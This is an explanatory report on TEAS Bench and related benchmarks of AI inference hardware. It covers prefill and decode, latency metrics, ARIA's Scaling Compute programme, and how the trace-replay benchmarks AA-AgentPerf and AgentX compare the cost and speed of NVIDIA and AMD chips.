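# TEAS Bench: a benchmark of cost and speed for AI agents on different chips

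## What TEAS Bench is and the terms needed to understand it

TEAS is a benchmark that measures the cost and speed of running AI agents on different data-centre chips. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, EPCC and Imperial College London released it on 1 September 2026, together with TEASBench, the software suite that runs it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder, funded the work under its Scaling Compute programme. EPCC is the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, and it hosts a large research installation of machines from Cerebras, one of the chip makers that TEAS covers. The benchmark is meant to show which hardware suits which buyer. According to EPCC's release announcement, *TEAS Bench* (2026), the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest because of how chips run language models.

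### Inference, prefill and decode

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Software first turns the input text into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word.

The model then works in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and produces the first output token. It also stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. During decode, it writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, and at each step it reads the stored results for earlier tokens instead of processing those tokens again. The cache takes a lot of memory. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 328 kilobytes per token for a 70-billion-parameter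 model, so a session of 30,000 tokens fills almost 10 gigabytes.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit in memory, and the chip has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do 989 trillion operations a second and fetch 3,352 gigabytes a second, which works out at 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, use that ratio as a dividing line. Work that needs more operations per byte runs at the pace of the arithmetic units, and work that needs fewer runs at the pace of the memory. For one layer with a weight matrix of *m* by *d* numbers, two bytes each, and *L* tokens going through it together, the figure is

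$$\text{operations per byte} = \frac{2mdL}{2\,(md + dL + mL)}$$

When *L* is small next to *m* and *d*, this ratio is roughly *L*. A decode step for a single user has *L* = 1, so the chip does about one operation for each byte it fetches, and nearly all of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. A prompt of 1,000 tokens going through a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives about 670, well above the point where arithmetic becomes the limit. This is why arithmetic is usually said to limit prefill and memory bandwidth to limit decode. The rule applies to prompts of ordinary length; memory bandwidth would also limit a prefill of 50 tokens run on its own.

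Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, illustrate the gap with a 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's older A100. The model's weights take up 14 gigabytes and the chip fetches 2,039 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least about 7 milliseconds and one user gets at most about 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic units alone could support roughly 22,000 tokens a second. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) attributes this gap to the design of data-centre GPUs, which have far more arithmetic capacity per unit of memory bandwidth than decode can use. A chip with a lower ratio would waste less of that capacity during decode but might do worse at prefill.

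### Measuring the speed of one answer

Time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. It includes prefill, and also any time the request spends in a queue or on the network. Under heavy load the queue can be the larger part, as Gaikwad notes in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (2026), a draft glossary that has no standing as a standard. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between the later tokens. Together they give the total time for a request:

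$$\text{total time} = \text{TTFT} + \text{TPOT} \times (\text{output tokens} - 1)$$

The formula subtracts one from the number of output tokens because TTFT already covers the first token. With a TTFT of 0.5 seconds, a TPOT of 20 milliseconds and 301 output tokens, the total is 0.5 + 0.020 × 300 = 6.5 seconds. Halving TPOT would save 3 seconds, while halving TTFT would save only 0.25 seconds. If the answer were 31 tokens long, the total would be 1.1 seconds and TTFT would account for nearly half of it.

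The identity is exact because it is the definition of TPOT rearranged. It holds only if everyone uses that definition, and NVIDIA's *Metrics*, the documentation for the measuring tool AIPerf, warns that some tools include TTFT in the average.

Throughput is the work a system completes per second across all its users. NVIDIA counts only output tokens. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counts both input and output tokens, including input read from the KV cache, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The difference is large for agents. In the recorded coding sessions in *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. A system that finished one request of that size every second would have a throughput of 444 tokens a second by NVIDIA's count and 142,460 by Artificial Analysis'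 count. Lau and colleagues prefer to count whole requests because, they argue, counting output tokens hides the work of reading long prompts.

### Why a chip has a curve and not one speed

Decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, so an operator can use more of them by serving several users in one batch. The chip fetches the weights once and applies them to each user's next token. *ShuntServe* (2026), a system for serving models on rented GPUs, sets the batch to the largest size that fits in memory.

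The weights are common to all users, but each user brings a separate KV cache, and the chip has to fetch that too. In imec's *What is your GPU*, a primer from the Belgian chip research centre, this is the source of the tension between throughput and the speed each user gets. A rough calculation shows its shape. Take a model whose weights fill 16 gigabytes of an H100's 80, and suppose that every user has a KV cache of 1 gigabyte, about 8,000 tokens for a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. If fetching data were the only thing that took time during decode, the figures would be these:

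| Users at once | Data fetched per step | Time per output token | Speed for each user | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 GB | 5.1 ms | 197 tokens/s | 197 tokens/s |
| 16 | 32 GB | 9.5 ms | 105 tokens/s | 1,676 tokens/s |
| 48 | 64 GB | 19.1 ms | 52 tokens/s | 2,514 tokens/s |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real system would be slower at every point. Going from one user to 16 cuts each user's speed by a little under half and multiplies throughput by more than eight. Going from 16 to 48 halves each user's speed again but increases throughput by only 50%. The memory is full at 64 users.

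Beyond that point, performance falls instead of levelling off. Arif and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 requests at once on a single NVIDIA H200 running an 8-billion-parameter model. The KV cache filled almost immediately, and the serving software had to suspend requests already under way and later redo much of their prefill. With long contexts, fewer requests are enough to fill the cache. Lau and colleagues calculate that an H100 running Llama 3.1 8B has room for about 14 sessions of 32,000 tokens.

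Operators also choose a point on the curve. Serving software can split a long prompt into chunks and run decode steps for other users between them, so that those users' answers don't stall while the chip processes the prompt. Smaller chunks keep waits short, but the chip has to fetch the weights again for every chunk. Lian and colleagues measured the effect on throughput using eight NVIDIA H20 chips running a 32-billion-parameter model under agent-like load. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, going from no chunking to the smallest chunks cut throughput from 6,400 to 5,440 tokens a second. With prompts of about 64,000 tokens, it fell from 5,130 to 2,050.

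A buyer choosing between two chips therefore has to compare two curves, which can cross. One chip may deliver more tokens when users tolerate slow answers, while the other delivers more at the speed an interactive coding product needs. For this reason, SemiAnalysis recommends comparing systems at the same speed per user rather than at their separate peaks.

### A coding agent over three turns

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. Bolin describes the loop. The program sends a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list files. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply. Benchmarks of hardware usually count each model call as a turn, and that is the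 sense here.)

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The token counts that follow are illustrative.

In turn 1, the prompt has 10,000 tokens, mostly standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, with the user's request at the end. The model writes a 40-token request to read a file. The program reads the file within milliseconds and appends its 3,000 tokens to the prompt.

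In turn 2, the prompt has grown to 13,040 tokens. The model writes a 300-token edit, and the program applies it and returns a 60-token confirmation.

In turn 3, the prompt is 13,400 tokens long, and the model writes a 30-token request to run the tests. The tests take 20 seconds. Meanwhile, the chip has no work to do for this session, and a fourth call can't begin until the results arrive.

Across the three turns the program has sent 36,440 tokens of input, but most of them were repeats. Each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so a server that has kept the KV cache needs to prefill only the new tokens. There are 10,000 of these in the first turn, 3,000 in the second and 60 in the third, for a total of 13,060, or a little over a third of the input. A prompt's length is therefore a poor guide to the work it causes, and *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long prompt with a cached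 opening may need less prefill than a short one that is new to the server. The saving is easily lost, because the repeated text has to match exactly. Bolin recalls a bug that made OpenAI's agent list some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses.

In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis replays, tool waits range from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds, with a median of about one second. The chip can serve other sessions during a wait. But the server must either keep the waiting session's KV cache in memory, where it takes up space, or remove it to make room for another session's cache and reload or recompute it afterwards.

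Researchers disagree about how much the speed of each call matters when no person is watching the tokens appear. Lian and colleagues argue that TTFT is close to irrelevant for agents and that operators should maximise throughput. They assume that each call produces 100 to 1,000 output tokens, so that decode takes up nearly all the time. Many calls are shorter. In the coding sessions that Lau and colleagues analysed, the median call had 9,995 input tokens and 32 output tokens. They also measured a TTFT of 1,139 milliseconds and a TPOT of 28 milliseconds for a 70-billion-parameter model under full coding-agent load. With those figures and 32 output tokens, the identity gives a call time of 2.0 seconds, more than half of it before the first token. Each turn has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up over a session, and the median session ran to 85 turns. An operator running thousands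 of unattended sessions may still prefer throughput, but someone waiting for a bug fix would probably prefer faster calls.

### Tests of hardware and tests of ability

TEAS is a benchmark of hardware, which keeps the model fixed, changes what it runs on, and measures times, rates and costs. "Benchmark" more often refers to a test of what a model can do. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real problems from public software projects and scores it on whether its fixes work. The same material can serve both purposes. Lau and colleagues use recorded SWE-bench sessions as a load for GPUs, regardless of whether the bug got fixed. The TEAS team uses accuracy only to check that a run finished cleanly.

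Benchmarks of this kind measure a configuration rather than a chip alone: one combination of model, chip, number of chips, number format and serving software. The result also depends on which parts of the system are measured. Gaikwad distinguishes the engine that runs the model, the service around it that handles requests, and the full agent system with its tools, and warns against comparing figures across these levels without adjustment. TEAS measures the full system, including the ordinary processor that runs the tools, so its time for a whole session can't be compared directly with a figure for the model engine alone.

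## 2024 to 2025: ARIA's call for a running benchmark of AI hardware

Scaling Compute, the ARIA programme that paid for TEAS, originally focused on the cost of training AI models. The UK Parliament established ARIA in January 2023 to fund research, according to Imperial College London's *New collaboration to transform the performance and sustainability of AI models* (2025). ARIA appoints a director for each programme, who chooses the projects and serves a limited term. Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who had co-founded a cloud-computing company, became the director of Scaling Compute. The programme started with about £50 million and now has nearly £100 million, according to ARIA's web page *Scaling Compute*. The increase includes £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, a test site for new hardware.

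### A target based on the cost of training

In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) argued that the usual ways of improving digital chips had stopped yielding gains and that physical systems offered another route. For instance, joining two wires adds their currents without the transistors that a digital circuit needs to add two numbers. After consulting other researchers, he decided to apply the idea to training. Most research on AI hardware already dealt with inference, and he thought that training did more to determine what models could do. Open questions included what to benchmark against besides MLPerf and whether ARIA had accurate estimates of cost at industrial scale.

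MLPerf is a family of standard tests maintained by the industry body MLCommons. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. ARIA's *Scaling compute* (2024), a call for proposals published in March 2024, used three of these workloads for ARIA's first targets. The aim was to cut the hardware cost of training large models by a factor of more than 1,000, without relying mainly on the most advanced chip factories.

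ARIA illustrated its starting point with an MLPerf result in which 512 NVIDIA H100s trained a GPT model to the required quality in 58.3 minutes. It put the cost at £4.4 million, including capital and operating costs. That is about £8,600 per GPU, so it must include the cost of owning the machines, not just using them for an hour. The run took about 497 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly £1,000 at an illustrative rent of £2 per GPU-hour. A cost target therefore means little until someone specifies whether the buyer owns or rents the hardware. By ARIA's method, a thousandfold cut would reduce the cost of the run to £4,400, about half the original cost per GPU.

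ARIA noted that the example left out network switches, optical cables and cooling, so the real cost would be higher.

ARIA planned from the beginning to have an outside team check these figures. The March 2024 call described a test and evaluation team that would review the models and cost estimates every six months, with an indicative budget of £3 million. Groups funded to develop hardware or simulators under the programme could not take that role. When ARIA advertised the role that June, in *Scaling compute* (2024), the budget had fallen to £1 million for one or two awards, and applicants had two weeks to respond. The work covered only training. The team would also have estimated the cost of the technologies that other ARIA teams were developing, and ARIA would have owned the intellectual property.

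In October 2024, ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* introduced the 12 research teams. Most were working on new circuits. For example, the company Normal Computing was building networks of coupled oscillators to invert matrices, an operation that some alternative training methods need. Two other teams were writing simulators to estimate the performance and cost of such components in a complete system.

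Aaron Zhao of Imperial College London, Luo Mai of the University of Edinburgh and Robert Mullins of the University of Cambridge lead one of the simulation projects. Mai (2024), in *Secured a prestigious ARIA grant with Imperial College & Cambridge University*, put its funding at £4.5 million, which Imperial describes as support for three years. The simulator represents a model as a compute graph (a map of its calculations and the data that pass between them) and assigns parts of the graph to hardware. In principle, it can estimate the performance of a chip that nobody has built. TEAS instead measures existing chips, which provides the kind of data needed to check a simulator's predictions.

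### What unsettled the targets

By February 2025 the starting point had moved, and Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, highlighted two events. OpenAI had released models that reason at length before answering, which improves results by using more computation during inference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had published new methods for training models much larger than the GPT-3 model in ARIA's targets. Bramhavar thought that many press reports had misjudged the size of DeepSeek's savings, but he still considered the work significant.

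The two events caused different problems. DeepSeek's methods lowered the cost of training on chips that anyone could already buy. If a new chip meets the thousandfold target against 2024 prices, but better software and ordinary chips have meanwhile made the same job 20 times cheaper, the new chip is only 50 times cheaper than what a buyer can already get. OpenAI's models cast doubt on whether training was the right thing to price. Bramhavar now distinguished pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose) and repeated inference, and noted that they place different demands on hardware. He admitted that ARIA had not specified or predicted this split.

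The workloads were also ageing. According to *About MLPerf Training*, MLCommons replaced its GPT-3 training test with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model. A target tied to the GPT-3 test would have still been in place after the test was replaced.

ARIA brought the 12 teams together and asked them which workloads to focus on, how it could help, and whether to replace the cost targets with a hardware specification such as operations per watt. The teams overwhelmingly preferred to keep cost. They argued that specifications miss much of what a technology can do, and that cost is the single most important measure of whether it gets out of the laboratory.

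A rating based on a specification such as peak operations per watt would include the arithmetic capacity that a GPU leaves idle during decode. Cost per completed job would reflect that waste, as well as the price of the memory and networking around the chip.

The teams added the condition that the accounting had to include all the costs, and ARIA's own £4.4 million example didn't meet it. For the kind of hardware these teams were developing, cost is also harder to establish than a specification. A laboratory can measure a prototype's energy use directly, but the price of a chip that no factory makes in volume is an estimate, and ARIA had acknowledged that such estimates contain many assumptions. The teams were also choosing the measure by which ARIA would judge them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from hardware buyers would be. I still find their argument convincing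 for comparing chips already on sale, because those chips have prices.

ARIA needed current figures to act on the preference for cost. The discussion produced requests for continuous cost accounting of existing commercial hardware, and for quick assessments of new workloads and the software improvements companies were applying to them. Bramhavar announced that ARIA would bring in a team to provide both. He presented this as a new step, which suggests that the June 2024 round had not left a team in place.

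### The February 2025 request for proposals

The new request, ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2025), came out the next day, 17 February. ARIA offered up to £2 million, including tax and overheads, and expected to make one award. Work would run from May 2025 to September 2027. Applications closed on 10 March, and ARIA planned to notify the winner on 4 April.

ARIA wanted a team that would regularly survey the best available AI models, choose representative ones and run them on commercial accelerators with the optimisations then in common use. The team would estimate performance and cost for pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. The chosen models had to have available code and data and fit on modestly sized hardware. The team would extrapolate from smaller tests to larger systems where appropriate.

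The budget explains some of these limits. £2 million over 29 months is about £69,000 a month for staff, computing and everything else. The 512-GPU system in ARIA's earlier example would have cost more than twice the whole award. ARIA therefore ruled out training large language models at full scale or creating entirely new ones.

Reports and usable code were due every quarter, twice as often as in the 2024 plan. In ARIA's sample schedule, a report on the choice of models came in month 3 and a first set of baseline measurements in month 6, with updates to each in months 9 and 12. Three months is still a long time in this field, but with reports every six months, both of the events that unsettled the original targets could have gone unreported until well after they happened.

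ARIA judged applicants on how comprehensively their methods modelled hardware costs. The methods had to cover processors, interconnect (the links that carry data between chips), cooling and energy. This criterion, which the June 2024 request had also used, filled the main gaps in the £4.4 million example.

The ownership terms changed so that ARIA no longer took the intellectual property itself. The team had to publish written work under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with attribution. It had to release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let others use and modify the code, including for commercial products. A hardware company that disliked its result could therefore inspect the method and run the code itself.

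ARIA also dropped the task of estimating costs for the programme's own experimental technologies. The teams developing those technologies would instead make the estimates and justify them to ARIA. The 2025 request doesn't repeat the rule that barred funded teams from the evaluation role, possibly because the benchmarking team would no longer directly assess its fellow grant holders.

### How TEAS compares with the request

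TEAS matches much of this specification, though EPCC describes only inference.

| | ARIA's request, February 2025 | TEAS, as announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference | Inference, including agentic workloads |
| Hardware | Commercial AI accelerators | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Tenstorrent and Cerebras chips |
| Cost | Processors, interconnect, cooling, energy and other critical parts | A single model for renting and buying |
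| Energy | Part of the cost model | Energy efficiency reported; measured energy still planned |
| Updates | Reports and code every quarter | Versioned workloads; no stated schedule |
| Openness | Creative Commons, MIT and Apache 2 licences | Open pipelines for reproducing results |

One possible explanation for the missing training results is that the team sent them to ARIA but didn't include them in TEAS. ARIA asked for quarterly reports to go directly to it and the other funded teams, though it also called for sharing with researchers more widely. If work began in May 2025, five reports would have been due before TEAS came out, and some of them could cover training.

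Alternatively, ARIA and the team may have narrowed the work as interest moved to inference. ARIA's account of the programme has shifted towards inference. In 2024 ARIA promised to cut the cost of training large models. Its retrospective, *Scaling Compute* (September 2026), describes the original target as a thousandfold cut in the cost of "running large-scale AI". It also says continuous benchmarking was introduced because models were becoming more interactive and agentic, whereas Bramhavar had cited reasoning models and DeepSeek at the time. The retrospective gives no benchmark results and doesn't mention TEAS.

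### Whether TEAS came out of this call

TEAS is probably the result of the February 2025 request, but the public record doesn't confirm it. ARIA's funding page for the programme, *Scaling Compute*, lists the request as archived and names no winner. EPCC credits the programme as a whole. That credit alone would be weak evidence that TEAS came from the request, because Scaling Compute also funds the simulation project, which involves two of the universities behind TEAS.

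Mai's list of grants and prizes, *Awards & Honors*, is a better clue because it includes a 2025 ARIA project called "Benchmarking AI Evolution", separate from the 2024 project on scaling AI compute. Its date and subject fit the request, and ARIA expected to make only one award. Mai is also the last author of *MoE-CAP* (2024), an earlier benchmark that, like TEAS, examines cost, accuracy and performance together. But Mai's involvement in TEAS is itself an inference, because the only team member named in EPCC's announcement is its author, Adrian Jackson.

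If the inference is right, one of the leaders of the simulation project also won the benchmarking contract, which the March 2024 rule would have prevented. The overlap has an advantage, because the same researchers could use measurements from real chips to improve their simulator. It also gives outsiders more reason to use the open pipelines to check the results. Under the terms of the request, ARIA's funding for updating the benchmark would end in September 2027.

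## June to August 2026: Benchmarks that replay coding-agent sessions

In mid-2026, most benchmarks of inference hardware still sent each system unrelated requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The TEAS team objects to this practice. Two research firms had already released benchmarks that replay recorded coding sessions instead. Artificial Analysis published *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) on 12 June, and SemiAnalysis released AgentX 1.0 on 24 August, eight days before TEAS.

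### Requests of fixed length

SemiAnalysis had itself built a fixed-length benchmark, *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), with three kinds of request: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out to represent chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarising. The prompts were random text, to prevent a server from reusing its KV cache from one request to the next. Reuse varies so much between workloads that picking a representative rate would have required a survey of real traffic. The benchmark ran every night on hundreds of chips, because serving software can improve within days. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gave an expanded version its present name, InferenceX.

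Tests like these are good at measuring a chip and its low-level software because every request requires about the same work, which makes small improvements easy to detect. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) mention a change to AMD's matrix routines that improved performance by 2.3% on fixed-length requests. In replayed sessions, variation in caching and scheduling can hide a gain that small. SemiAnalysis still uses its fixed-length results as a baseline and to track how the software for a model matures.

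Fixed-length tests leave out most of the work of managing a long session. In AgentX, the median request has about 320 input tokens for every output token, compared with eight in a test with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. Quilici and colleagues report that a server can read more than 95% of the input from its KV cache. At 95%, a prompt of 142,000 tokens leaves about 7,100 to prefill, which is close to the 8,000 in the fixed-length test. But the system also has to store the results for the other 135,000 tokens, find them again and read them while other sessions compete for the same memory.

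NVIDIA's B300 has 50% more memory than its B200, so it could hold more of the sessions' data in AgentX. With 384 sessions running at once, a B300 system already had 91% of its input in the chips' own memory. A B200 system with 196 sessions had only 73% there and had to fetch nearly 20% from the host computer's slower memory. The B300 also costs more, and Quilici and colleagues found the two chips quite similar after adjusting for cost.

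Tests that use fixed-length requests can miss problems that appear in long sessions. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, AMD's MI355X could serve short, single requests on the first day with vLLM, a widely used open serving program. But the same combination was unusable for long sessions in the first week.

### Trace replay

Trace-replay benchmarks record agent sessions once and send the same recorded requests to every system they test. Running the agents live would give the systems different work, because a model doesn't always take the same steps.

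Both new benchmarks are closed-loop, meaning a simulated agent sends its next request only after it receives the previous answer and waits for the recorded or simulated tool time to pass. A faster system therefore gets further through the sessions in the same period. SemiAnalysis notes that this can slightly change the mix of requests each system receives, especially when few agents are running.

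Replay also removes the consequences of a bad answer, because the next recorded request arrives regardless of what the model has just written.

### How AA-AgentPerf works

Artificial Analysis recorded three open models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5) as they used the agent program OpenCode to fix reported problems in public software projects. Sessions last up to 200 turns, and prompts range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with an average of 27,000. Participating companies receive 500 sessions, averaging 38 requests each, for tuning their systems. The full test set stays private so that nobody can tune for it.

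Each simulated agent works through one session after another until the test ends. Every session starts with new text, so the server cannot reuse a cache from an earlier stage of the test.

At launch, the benchmark measured how many agents a system could serve at a given quality of service. Artificial Analysis based its targets on the speeds of services that sell access to models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the targets were 20, 60 and 180 output tokens a second. Three-quarters of requests had to reach the target speed, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10 seconds at the lowest speed, 5 at the middle one and 3 at the highest.

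The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed down the limit. For instance, if a system passed with 64 agents and failed with 128, the test tried 96 next. Only periods in which every agent had been active for at least 30 seconds counted towards the result.

Systems could reuse their KV caches, as commercial services do. They could also use two other common techniques:

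- **Speculative decoding** uses a quick method, often a small model, to guess several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the guesses together.
- **Disaggregated serving** gives prefill and decode to separate groups of chips.

Artificial Analysis's description of AA-AgentPerf as the first inference benchmark to allow all three is too broad, because Chen and colleagues had accepted disaggregated systems for one model in October 2025. Allowing cache reuse was the bigger change, since the random prompts Chen and colleagues used had ruled it out.

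Optimisations can also make a model's answers worse, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Artificial Analysis's launch announcement said that accuracy verification would prevent a system from gaining capacity this way, but it didn't explain the procedure. The current methodology describes a check on token counts but none on answer quality, so readers can't yet confirm that the benchmark prevents such gains.

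The original lead metric was agents per megawatt:

$$\text{agents per megawatt} = \frac{\text{agents served at the target speed}}{\text{measured accelerator power in megawatts}}$$

Artificial Analysis measures the power used under load by the chips and their attached memory, but not by ordinary processors, networking or cooling. A data centre with a one-megawatt supply could therefore serve fewer agents than the reported figure.

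### The first results and the change of metric

The first results covered NVIDIA and AMD systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA reported these figures for two of its own products:

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per GPU | 57.5 | 1.4 |

GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked GPUs, and H200 is a GPU from an older generation. GB300 served about 41 times as many agents per GPU but only 24 times as many per megawatt, because each of its GPUs draws more power. Dividing agents per GPU by agents per megawatt gives a power draw of about 940 watts per GPU for GB300 and 540 for H200. NVIDIA advertises the per-megawatt advantage as "up to 20x".

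NVIDIA reported these figures for a target of 30 tokens a second, although the lowest target Artificial Analysis had published was 20. NVIDIA used the published targets of 20 and 60 in a separate announcement. This difference matters when combining figures from different reports, because a system can serve more agents at a slower target.

In the trade-press article *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, Callahan (2026) gives a figure of 3,551 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second for an AMD system with eight MI355X chips. Callahan's figure for GB300 at the same speed is 91,507, about 26 times as many.

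Part of that gap comes from tuning. NVIDIA supplied the configurations for GB300 and B300, while Artificial Analysis built those for MI355X and H200. It warned that its own configurations might have more room for improvement and that AMD's software for this model was still immature. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro configurations had improved almost daily since the model's release. The systems also differ in size, and a 72-GPU rack can divide up the work in ways that eight chips can't. The result therefore fairly describes the systems running in June, but it is a poor estimate of the difference between the two chips.

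Artificial Analysis has since changed what *AA-AgentPerf* measures. Its results page used to plot agents per megawatt against end-to-end speed. The page now leads with total throughput per megawatt against output speed, using a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test now runs each system with several fixed numbers of agents, rather than searching for the largest number that meets a target. It keeps the results that no other configuration of that system beats on both throughput and speed. Each run lasts until every agent has finished at least three sessions and the system has spent at least 10 minutes in a steady state.

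The old metric was easier for a buyer to picture, but it depended heavily on which targets were chosen. A system that managed 59 tokens a second with 1,000 agents got no credit for those agents at the 60-token target, whereas the new curve would show that result. The token totals include cached input, but they still roughly measure completed work when systems run the same model, because every system replays the same sessions.

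Artificial Analysis also reports throughput per chip and per dollar of hourly rent. It takes rental prices from the data company Silicon Data and makes its own estimates for chips that Silicon Data doesn't price.

### How AgentX works

AgentX starts from sessions that SemiAnalysis employees ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Employees who opted in sent their requests through a proxy, a program that recorded the traffic on its way to the model. By August 2026 the proxy had collected more than 8,000 coding-agent sessions, with 3.4 million requests that cost more than $3 million. SemiAnalysis published 393 of the sessions for version 1.0.

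The published data contain no prompts, code or tool results. As SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* explains, each input is split into 64-token blocks, and each block is replaced by a hash, a value calculated from its text and the blocks before it. If the second prompt in a session begins with the whole of the first, their hashes match until the new text starts. NVIDIA's measuring tool, AIPerf, fills the blocks with synthetic code before the test, but because of these matches a server can still reuse its cache as it would have with the original session.

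The replay also keeps the length and timing of requests and the branches of each session. About 44% of the sessions use subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts with fresh prompts. Several can run at once, and the main agent often waits for their results before it continues. Because a subagent begins with no cached text, its first request needs a full prefill. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, adding more sessions causes bursts of subagents to arrive together, and TTFT worsens more than the speed of later tokens. In a fixed-length test, adding users makes the batch larger without changing the kind of work in it.

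The recordings show when requests happened but not always why. If the main agent originally waited 17 seconds while a subagent worked, AIPerf sends the next request only after the subagent has finished and 17 seconds have passed, because the main agent might have been doing other work for some of that time. A system that finished the subagent's job in 5 seconds would still wait the remaining 12. AgentX may therefore understate how much very fast hardware would shorten a session.

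Each test begins between 25% and 75% of the way through the recorded sessions, so that the system starts with a realistic load. Warm-up requests fill the KV cache, and measurement then lasts an hour. SemiAnalysis had reason to specify the warm-up, because the rules for the first version of InferenceMAX didn't mention one. NVIDIA included a warm-up phase in a submission, while AMD assumed that it couldn't. The three companies then agreed to ban warm-up and make the runs longer.

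Synthetic text can distort measurements of speculative decoding, because guesses about meaningless code may succeed more or less often than guesses about real code. SemiAnalysis therefore uses a separate set of coding tasks to measure how many guessed tokens the main model accepts, and makes the serving software use that number during the replay. This treats all chips equally, but part of the measured speed then comes from another test.

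The synthetic prompts can't test whether the model's answers are good, so accuracy needs separate checks. Quilici and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis validates the accuracy of every published configuration. They also describe a fault that a benchmark of speed alone would have missed, in which SGLang, another open serving program, put cached data in the wrong positions. In a test with a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, the system retrieved 2 of 128 hidden items correctly before the repair and all 128 afterwards.

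The full dataset has contexts of up to a million tokens, and a second version limits them to 256,000 for models that can't handle longer ones. All the sessions come from one company's staff using one agent program, Claude Code. SemiAnalysis considers them fairly representative because so many people use Claude Code for programming, but other agent programs add less text to their prompts and would put less strain on memory.

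### The cost of a million tokens

AgentX turns throughput into a cost by using an assumed hourly price for each chip:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{price per chip-hour} \times 1{,}000{,}000}{\text{tokens per second per chip} \times 3{,}600}$$

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* compares GB300 NVL72 with MI355X at equal speeds per user on the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both use FP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. SemiAnalysis assumes $2.31 per chip-hour for GB300 and $1.50 for MI355X. These are its July 2026 estimates of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run the chips, so they don't apply directly to renters. At 55 tokens a second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.006 on GB300 and $0.049 on MI355X, about eight times as much. At 97 tokens a second, they cost $0.016 and $0.124.

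The GB300 figure implies about 107,000 tokens a second per chip. SemiAnalysis lists about 1,100 agents for this result, and at 55 tokens a second each, they would generate only about 61,000 tokens a second across the entire system. The million tokens must therefore be mostly input, much of it from the cache, so the cost isn't comparable with a price for output tokens.

The published gap could also depend substantially on how SemiAnalysis counts chips. For systems that separate prefill from decode, it divides throughput by the number of chips in one of the two groups instead of by the total. NVIDIA's most competitive GB300 systems for this model separate them. In a hypothetical system with 24 chips for prefill and 16 for decode, counting only the 16 would make the cost look 2.5 times lower than it was. Correcting for that would reduce an eightfold advantage to a little over threefold.

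AMD does better in some other comparisons. On GLM 5.3, another open Chinese model, SemiAnalysis reports 18,357 tokens a second per chip for Nvidia's B300 and 17,397 for AMD's MI355X, both at 82 tokens a second per user. At $2.26 and $1.50 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about 3.4 cents on B300 and 2.4 cents on MI355X. That makes MI355X 30% cheaper per token. SemiAnalysis gives the saving as 43%, but that is how much more B300 costs than MI355X.

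The serving software can also change which company's chips are more cost-efficient. On GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second, Quilici and colleagues found NVIDIA's chips up to five times more cost-efficient than AMD's when both ran SGLang. When AMD's chips ran the company's own program, ATOM, they beat NVIDIA's GB300 on cost over part of the range. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August, three days before the launch article came out, when improvements to vLLM put B200 ahead.

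### How the two benchmarks differ

| | AA-AgentPerf | AgentX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of sessions | Open models fixing problems in public projects | SemiAnalysis employees using Claude Code |
| Input per request | Average of about 27,000 tokens | Median of about 142,000 tokens |
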